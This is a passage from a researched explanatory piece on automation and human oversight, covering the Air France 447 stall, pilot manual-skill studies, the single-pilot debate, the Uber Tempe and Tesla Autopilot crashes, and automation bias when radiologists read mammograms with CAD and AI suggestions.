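Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. More reliable automation makes the problem worse by giving them less practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

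She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. But a simulator can reproduce only the faults someone has thought of, so operators should also learn general strategies for unfamiliar ones. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine can do it automatically. An aircraft cannot be shut down in the air, so someone or something has to keep it stable.

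### The stall of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later and published the official account of what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague had 6,547. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

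A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and he asks his colleague several times to descend. |
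| 02:10:36 | The speed display on the left side recovers after 29 seconds. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet. |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up, and the stall warning stops. |
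| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

Everyone on board died. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA concluded that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. Whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings that the warning depended on, so it stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could easily have thought that lowering the nose was a mistake.

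### Skill, training, displays and trust

The BEA found that neither copilot had practised flying by hand, or dealing with unreliable airspeed, at high altitude. Both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but it did not include the stream of failure messages that appeared on the real flight. In their stall exercises, they had known that a stall was coming and had flown at about 10,000 feet, where the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is much larger than at cruising altitude.

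The pilot flying also handled the aircraft badly. He moved his sidestick almost from one stop to the other and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA attributed his first reaction partly to surprise and stress, but could not fully explain why he kept raising the nose.

None of this proves that automation had weakened his skills, because nobody knows whether he had ever been better at flying by hand at high altitude. The investigators point out that pilots did no manual flying at that altitude and that their training did not make up for it. The accident therefore fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations better than her point about experts whose skills decline.

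The displays gave the crew little help. The computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but they did not display a message saying so. Instead, the pilots saw a list of consequences. It included a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying fear that the aircraft was going too fast. The cockpit also had no display of the angle of attack.

Other crews had responded in similar ways. The BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that nearly all those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Their mistake did no harm because their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, whereas Air France 447 climbed steeply.

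The BEA's analysis supports a narrower and more mixed account of the accident than the one commentators often give, that the pilots trusted automation too much. The BEA thinks the pilot probably followed the flight director, a pair of bars on his display that show which way to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and at times they directed him to raise the nose. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. These would be cases of misuse, but ignoring a true stall warning would be disuse. The BEA presents the pilots' beliefs as possibilities because the recordings show what they said and did, but not why.

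### What 16 airline pilots could do by hand

One accident can't show how well pilots in general fly without automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Another pilot sat beside each of them and carried out routine tasks on request, but was not allowed to give advice or point out problems.

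The researchers first tested hand-flying. The pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, and then by hand without it. Each pilot had three course, three speed and three altitude assignments in each condition. The table shows how many of the 48 assignments of each type the pilots missed.

| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
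|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet most of the group's errors were small. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The differences in the table were not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real one. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

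The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. All had learned this method, but none still practised it. They could operate the equipment but lost track of what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

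The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have announced the failures.

| Failed instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

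The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at most twice, and the others triggered it 4 to 13 times. The pilots knew they were in a test, so a real failure at night might have surprised them more.

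Pilots who said their regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines train pilots on a few familiar failures, which would leave them unprepared for the rest.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft remained good, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the flight deteriorated considerably. Casner and colleagues warn that hand-flying skills last only if pilots learn them thoroughly at the start, so their results may not apply to pilots whose early training included less hand-flying.

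About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps pilots who stop following the flight when automation is on lose the habit of thinking ahead. But the correlations could also arise because some people concentrate less well at everything.

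### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Even a person whose skills are intact can be slow to recover from a failure if she doesn't know what the system was doing when it failed. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. They stayed more aware when they had kept more control over the decisions. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade much, so this effect is separate from the one Casner and colleagues studied.

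The result did not hold everywhere. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, compared several ways of dividing another control task between person and computer. Recovery after a failure was almost unrelated overall to how much the computer did, and people tended to have better awareness of the situation with more automation.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such studies in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked automation by degree, which is higher when a system does more of four tasks (gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or does them with less human involvement. TCAS, for example, automates more of the decision when it orders a climb than when it only announces traffic. For each study, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation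 and people's results. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to help while it works and hurt once it stops working. The correlations measure how consistently the studies agreed on the direction of the effects, but a designer can't use them to estimate how large the loss would be. Few of the studies had reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly.

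They also concluded that the danger rises most when automation starts to choose actions as well as interpret information. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in studies where automation did this, but only two of the six studies in that group had measured such performance. The advice to keep people involved in decisions is plausible but needs more evidence.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt more broadly that researchers can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what happens there.

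This has some support from the makeup of the studies, nearly all of which tested students or other novices. In one exception, Metzger and Parasuraman tested professional air traffic controllers and found no relation between the degree of automation and performance, either before or after a breakdown. A single study can't settle the matter, and the general trade-off is still a reasonable warning. But an airline would be unwise to use the averages to decide how much of a particular cockpit to automate.

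### More practice, and the case for a second pilot

The BEA recommended that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, require regular exercises in which pilots approach a stall and recover by hand, including at high altitude. EASA later added the prevention of and recovery from upsets such as stalls to airline pilots' regular training. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Later that year it adopted a rule requiring US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly manually without reliable airspeed.

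These measures address the gaps the BEA found. They do less for navigation and diagnosis, where Casner's pilots had the most difficulty. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but still follows the flight director practises moving the controls, while the computer still works out where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise the thinking tasks more, which they could do partly on a computer-based simulator. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, but doubt that people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails.

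Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the number of pilots. In "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA's stated reasons for studying the idea were technological progress, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the needs of the industry. The resulting research includes the *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), which covers the reduced crew in cruise.

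A pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Today one of two pilots may rest in the cockpit for no more than 45 minutes. In simulator tests, crews who had to end the longer rest early reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The tests did not show that grogginess after sleep harmed performance, but they had few participants, and earlier research suggests that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well new cockpit systems would help, because the manufacturers had not provided details.

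Air France 447 shows that a resting pilot can be of little use in a sudden emergency. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the aircraft had stalled. He had not seen what led up to the stall, and the copilots couldn't explain it to him. The accident is weaker evidence that a second pilot at the controls prevents disasters, since two pilots were there throughout. But the second copilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, and a pilot flying alone would have had nobody to do that.

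EASA concluded in June 2025 that there was not enough evidence to show that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two with current cockpit designs. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes this finding and reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before proceeding. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considered the idea stalled for now, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, thinks Airbus's Dragonfly and similar automation projects may remain at the research stage for some years.

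Unions want a permanent commitment to two pilots. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and says it wants at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. It is concerned about jobs across aviation as well as safety. In the United States, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed one pilot to fly some Cessna Citation business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, none of them airliners.

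Cockpits can become more automated even if they still have two pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, and developers were demonstrating cockpit systems in Cologne. If such systems take over more navigation and diagnosis, both pilots will get less practice at the tasks that Casner's pilots found hardest.

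## Driver assistance: trust among untrained users

A carmaker can't send its customers back to a simulator when it finds a gap in their skills, as an airline can with its pilots. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, list the conditions that let pilots and automation take turns flying. Airlines select and train pilots and put two in each cockpit. The pilots follow strict procedures, air traffic controllers help them, and they usually have far more time to act than drivers do. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea, while a driver often has a few seconds to act.

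The driver who supervises a car's automation is also its buyer. In *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen (2001) expected comfort features to win drivers over more easily than safety features, because drivers notice the benefit directly. They also warned that driving was turning into supervision, which people do badly. A carmaker that sells relief from driving must still ask the buyer to watch the road as closely as before.

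SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when needed. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a particular area.

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Drivers were often unsure how much control they had and frequently overestimated how well the car would cope with bad weather or complicated traffic. Those who overestimated the car paid less attention and were more likely to do other things, such as use a phone. Trust generally grew as drivers got used to the system.

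Experience can mislead drivers when failures are rare. Suppose a car model makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, and its owners each drive 10,000 miles a year. More than a third of them would see no mistake in their first year and might conclude that the car doesn't make any. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which people braked later in an emergency when the automation had been fully reliable than when it had been right half the time, perhaps because they expected the car to brake for them.

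### Failures in the simulator

In the late 1990s Dick de Waard and colleagues in the Netherlands tested 20 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself on an automated highway. The car either led a line of vehicles or followed the one in front by 1 second or 0.25 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a quarter of a second is a gap of 22 feet. The researchers then made the automation fail, so that drivers had to take over speed control to avoid getting even closer. Only half did so.

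The drivers rated this ride as the riskiest, so they recognized some danger, at least in hindsight. Some may have missed the failure, while others may have waited for the car to correct itself. De Waard and colleagues concluded that drivers who may have to take over should not have a passive role, and that a failure should be easy to notice. With only 20 drivers, the true share who would fail to act could be from about 27 to 73 percent.

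A car can also miss a danger that the driver can see and carry on as before. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton studied this problem in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. Greenlee told the Texas radio station KTTZ that participants in this research had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at intersections from cars that stuck out into their lane. By the end of the drive, participants detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly.

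Greenlee attributes this decline to the amount of attention the task requires. Too much trust in the car can't easily explain it, because the participants knew they had to look for hazards and found the monitoring demanding and stressful. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that in a second study, the ability to react to hazards fell by up to 21 percent after 40 minutes.

In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), a press release about the second study, Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automated cars can handle every situation, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". That is a strong conclusion for a study of students in a simulator. People also get tired when they drive by hand, so a decline over 40 minutes doesn't show how much automation contributed. De Winter and colleagues mention experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of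 the road, because drivers who were motivated to watch had more attention to spare. But hazards that a car fails to detect are much rarer on real roads than in these simulators, so drivers have less reason to keep looking.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an experimental system that did all the driving along a fixed route. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel, monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

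| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet away, and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second | |
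| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour | |

The operator had much more preparation than a car buyer gets. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies moved into the road. After training, she had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber prohibited phone use and told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

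Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that "complacency" only renames the failure is somewhat persuasive here. She put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off, so she had not gradually lost concentration while watching the car that night. Perhaps dozens of earlier trips had convinced her that the car didn't need watching, but the investigators had no direct evidence of this. She told them that she had been using the car's control tablet,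 but its data contradicted her.

Uber had also removed protections that didn't depend on her. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have spotted the pedestrian and might have discouraged her from watching television.

The Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard, in case the detection was false. If it was then too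 late to avoid a crash, it did not brake hard. Like the designer of a collision alarm, Uber accepted some missed dangers to reduce false alarms, and it relied on the operator to respond to the dangers its system missed.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. More operators had probably broken the rule, since nobody had reported the operator in Tempe and there is no evidence that anyone had checked her videos.

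The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

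### Tesla's Autopilot and its recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. In August 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. In 2022 it extended the investigation to how Tesla monitored and enforced drivers' attention (NHTSA, 2023).

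NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

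| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Five seconds is usually enough time to stop a car. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 510 feet in that time. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the Volvo in Tempe could, the car stops in about 330 feet. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had braking data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

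These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention, so the requirements were a poor test of whether they were watching the road. But the figures don't measure how common inattention is among Autopilot users, because crash files leave out attentive drivers who brake in time.

The crash data do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. Tesla mostly receives automatic data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA therefore could not establish a reliable crash rate. The agency bases its case against Autopilot on how the crashes happened and how the system compares with its rivals.

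NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a capable system that was easy to switch on. NHTSA argued that this combination encouraged drivers to be overconfident. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and then switched its own steering off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

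That difference matters because a driver who gets involved should find it easy to stay involved. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. In most of the cases NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later. These drivers were wrong about which part of the automation was on, though they may not have trusted it too much.

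In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about two million cars, and updated their software remotely. The update added checks on drivers when they switched on automatic steering, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed these checks could lose access to the feature. Four months later NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*.

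Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that the regulator asked how Tesla had tested its Autopilot update on people, and whether the warnings were adequate when something covered the camera that watches the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The case illustrates a weakness of recalls for this kind of defect. Engineers can test whether a new brake part holds, but they have to observe drivers for a long time to learn whether a warning keeps them attentive.

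Courts have divided the blame differently from case to case. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a 2019 Florida crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. In Tempe only the operator faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had criticised her employer at length.

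### Hands, eyes, roads and names

The simplest way to monitor drivers is to check whether they are holding the steering wheel. Tesla originally relied mainly on this method, and the company's crash records are the best evidence that it isn't enough. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or ignore the system's warnings. One driver ignored warnings before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a partly automated car hit the side of a truck.

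A camera that follows the driver's eyes or head measures something closer to attention. It would have caught the operator in Tempe, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, if the car had responded to what the camera recorded. The Department for Transport review lists such cameras among the most common recommendations but calls for future studies to evaluate driver monitoring, so the evidence that it prevents crashes is still thin. A driver can look straight at a hazard without noticing it, as people did with the gauges in Duley's engine-monitoring experiment. Greenlee's study also suggests that a warning to look at the road doesn't help someone who is already looking and getting worse at it.

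Carmakers can also restrict where a system works. If it cannot handle crossing traffic, they can stop drivers from switching it on where there are intersections. In July 2023 a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Virginia, the kind of road such a limit would exclude. Unlike the other remedies, this one works even if the driver is inattentive. It is less useful against the frontal crashes that happened on ordinary motorways, and nobody has measured how many crashes it would prevent.

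De Winter and colleagues debate a different approach, "haptic shared control", in which the driver keeps steering while the car applies gentle forces to the wheel. Either can overrule the other by pushing harder. Abbink argues that this keeps drivers involved and lets them catch the automation's mistakes. A co-author replies that letting the car and driver take turns is a more promising way to make roads safer. They agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns in simple ones. Sharing also provides much less of the comfort that persuades people to buy the system.

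A system's name may shape what drivers expect of it before they have used it. NHTSA argued that "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself, whereas rivals use words such as "assist" and "team". Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most a third for any other name.

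The survey measured first impressions, and most respondents would learn more if they bought the car. Some might not, since drivers in the Department for Transport review were still confused about systems they had used. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing was misleading. Two months later the department said Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. An accurate name takes little effort to adopt, so it is worth having even if its effect is small, but it can't keep drivers alert for 40 minutes.

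Better driver education is another common proposal. It could correct widespread misconceptions about what a car can do. The Tempe crash gives little reason to expect education to do more, since the operator had passed written and driving tests on the system and knew the rule against phone use.

### Passengers in driverless taxis

Passengers in a Level 4 taxi have no duty to watch the road, so a lapse of attention does no harm. Their main decision is whether to get in. Many people have disliked the idea of giving up control. Drivers in De Waard's study named it as a drawback of the automated highway, and Brookhuis and colleagues describe a European survey from the 1990s in which drivers were reluctant to hand over the car except in an emergency, such as sudden illness. These people had never used a driverless taxi, and they were thinking as drivers rather than passengers.

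Passengers in a self-driving taxi learn whether it brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but very little about how safe it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company's taxis have a serious crash every million miles, another's have one every 100,000 miles, and a regular passenger travels 1,000 miles a year. About 99.9 percent of the first company's regular passengers and 99 percent of the second's would have no serious crash in a year. Almost everyone would have the same reassuring experience, although the second service is ten times as dangerous.

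Passengers therefore depend on crash records that companies and regulators collect over millions of miles, so their trust in the taxi is partly trust in the company's honesty, which Lee and See would class as trust in purpose. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had not shown them the dragging at first.

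People outside the taxi rely on it too. De Winter and colleagues note that pedestrians can take advantage of automated cars, for instance by stepping into the road and expecting the car to stop. A pedestrian who does this is trusting a machine she did not choose to use and whose record she has probably never seen.

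## Computer-aided mammogram reading: from cockpit aids to AI advice

Radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, can study each image for much longer than the few seconds a driver may have to notice a car's mistake. They can also check the computer's advice against the image itself. This makes mammogram reading a good test of whether automation bias occurs outside the cockpit. Researchers can also check who was right, because biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer.

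A reader can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman for unnecessary tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom they don't recall.

### Cancers the computer did not mark

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. A CAD tool marks areas that may be abnormal, and the reader decides what they are. One early tool, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90 percent of cancers in one evaluation, but it placed an average of two marks per case, most of them false. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, it had no significant effect on the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

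*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the tool is wrong. The tool had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, so the researchers put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with the tool's marks. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without the tool.

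| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with CAD recalled fewer women of every type. Part of the difference may come from that group being more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers is due to this reluctance, CAD itself lowered detection by 16 points for unmarked cancers and only 4 for wrongly marked ones. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those, readers still detected 33 percent of unmarked cancers with CAD and 54 percent without it.

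Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have looked less carefully at images without marks. Or they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the makers designed the tool only to draw attention to things.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. In each set of cases in the earlier trial, only one or two of the 7 to 13 unmarked cases were cancers, compared with 9 of 27 in the new set. The researchers had hidden this change, and four of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

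### Wrong advice from AI

Newer tools learn from large collections of images and often judge the whole case as well as marking parts of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond when such a judgement is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

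| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was.

These differences probably overstate the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists never rated the images without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right on their own. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that its error rate limits how far the figures apply to real practice.

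A 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 when the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group probably had only three readers, but the pattern matches the one in mammography.

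Experience may protect readers less when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked without AI, then used a commercial AI tool six weeks later. Their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

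The readers' eye movements changed much less. On these cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to have nearly halved detection, unless readers specifically skipped the area with the cancer. The result better fits Alberdi's second explanation, that readers see something and then decide it is harmless.

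The same readers got better at clearing healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, and specificity in these cases rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie shows one example in which the AI gave its three marks low suspicion scores of 10 to 35 percent. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. A mark with a low score may therefore reassure readers, which helps healthy women but harms those with cancer.

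### Why screening can still improve

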